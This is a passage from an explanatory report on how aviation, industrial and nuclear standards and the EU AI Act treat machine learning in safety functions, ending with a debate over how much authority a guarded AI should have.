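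The standard is late. EUROCAE opened the draft for comment in August 2025 and originally aimed to publish it by the end of that year, but then moved the target to 30 June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it among the standards under development. Companies are working from the draft in the meantime. For instance, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) cites the consultation version in work on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight.

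### Factories and nuclear plants

The main reference for industry in general is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024. It sorts AI by its role in relation to a safety function, which is an action such as tripping the reactor.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | At the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety system, either making decisions or only running diagnostics | Decides when to trip, or checks the trip's sensor |
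| B | Helps engineers develop the safety system | Drafts the trip's program |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Moves the cooling valve, and so affects how often the trip has to act |
| D | Can't affect the safety function | Predicts pump wear on a separate computer |

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing safety standards. Class II doesn't fully meet those standards, but other known methods can make up the difference. For Class III, no known methods are good enough. Both classifications matter because the same network could be acceptable for predicting pump wear but unacceptable for deciding when to trip.

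Martín and colleagues write that one method the report suggests is to run several different networks and take a majority vote of their outputs. Common-cause failures limit the benefit here too. If each of three networks is wrong once in 1,000 times, the majority is wrong about three times in a million when their errors are independent, but about 100 times in a million when all three share a tenth of their errors.

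TR 5469 gives guidance but imposes no requirements. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies that published it, are preparing a successor, TS 22440, that would turn the guidance into requirements, but it was still a draft in 2025. Until they finish it, a company that wants to use a neural network inside a safety system has to justify it mostly under standards written for conventional software.

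Nuclear regulators have also neither banned AI outright nor given it general permission. The American, British and Canadian regulators published joint considerations on AI in September 2024. They consider how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has, and they expect the most evidence where both are high. The paper created no new requirements, so an AI in a control or safety function would still have to meet the existing rules for such systems. Nobody yet knows how to show that a neural network is as reliable as those rules require, which in practice favours advisory uses such as inspection and maintenance.

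### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. The Act classes a safety component as "high-risk" in two situations. The first is when it belongs to a product, such as a machine or a pressure vessel, that falls under listed EU safety laws and needs an independent assessment before sale. The second is when it helps manage critical infrastructure, namely road traffic, important digital systems, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity.

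An AI that decided when to trip the reactor would probably be high-risk, as a safety component of pressure equipment. The answer is less clear for an AI that only adjusts the set point. Its owners could argue that its failure endangers nobody because the trip still works, but that argument depends on how independent the trip is from the AI. The pump-wear predictor would normally not be high-risk.

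Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists risk management, data controls, transparency and human oversight among the duties on high-risk systems. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Existing safety laws still apply in the meantime, so the delay doesn't permit a plant to weaken its trip.

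The Act applies these duties to aircraft indirectly, through aviation rules, by amending the EU's main aviation law. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 to prepare for that.

### How much authority should a guarded AI have?

Some pilots think EASA's cautious start already goes too far. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers. It warned against any framework that could be read as giving AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical settings. It considers AI unsuitable for such uses if nobody can follow its reasoning, and wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system.

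Developers of guarded systems would reply that the AI doesn't have to be understandable if something simpler can always stop it. The distillation column case supports this, since an AI moved the column's valves for almost a year while the plant kept its conventional shutdown equipment. Auto GCAS saved an unconscious pilot, which is evidence against requiring a human decision every time. But it supports giving authority to a simple, verified guard, and is little evidence for giving it to a learned system.

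Critics who want learned software kept out of safety functions needn't oppose either arrangement. A plant can let a network move the cooling valve and keep the trip entirely conventional, which satisfies the critics and gives the developers most of what they want. That is probably the right division for a process like the reactor, which has a measurable limit and a clear safe state. A rule that allowed only advice would give up efficiency there for little extra safety.

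The harder disagreement is about tasks that no simple guard can check. If a network detects other aircraft in a camera image, a guard could catch its mistakes only by detecting those aircraft too. A second sensor such as radar may do that in some conditions, but otherwise the network has no independent protection, so its assurance level can't be lowered. Excluding learned software would then mean doing without the function. EASA argues that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods can't, and a network that only adds a warning may well be one of them, as long as pilots keep looking out of the window.
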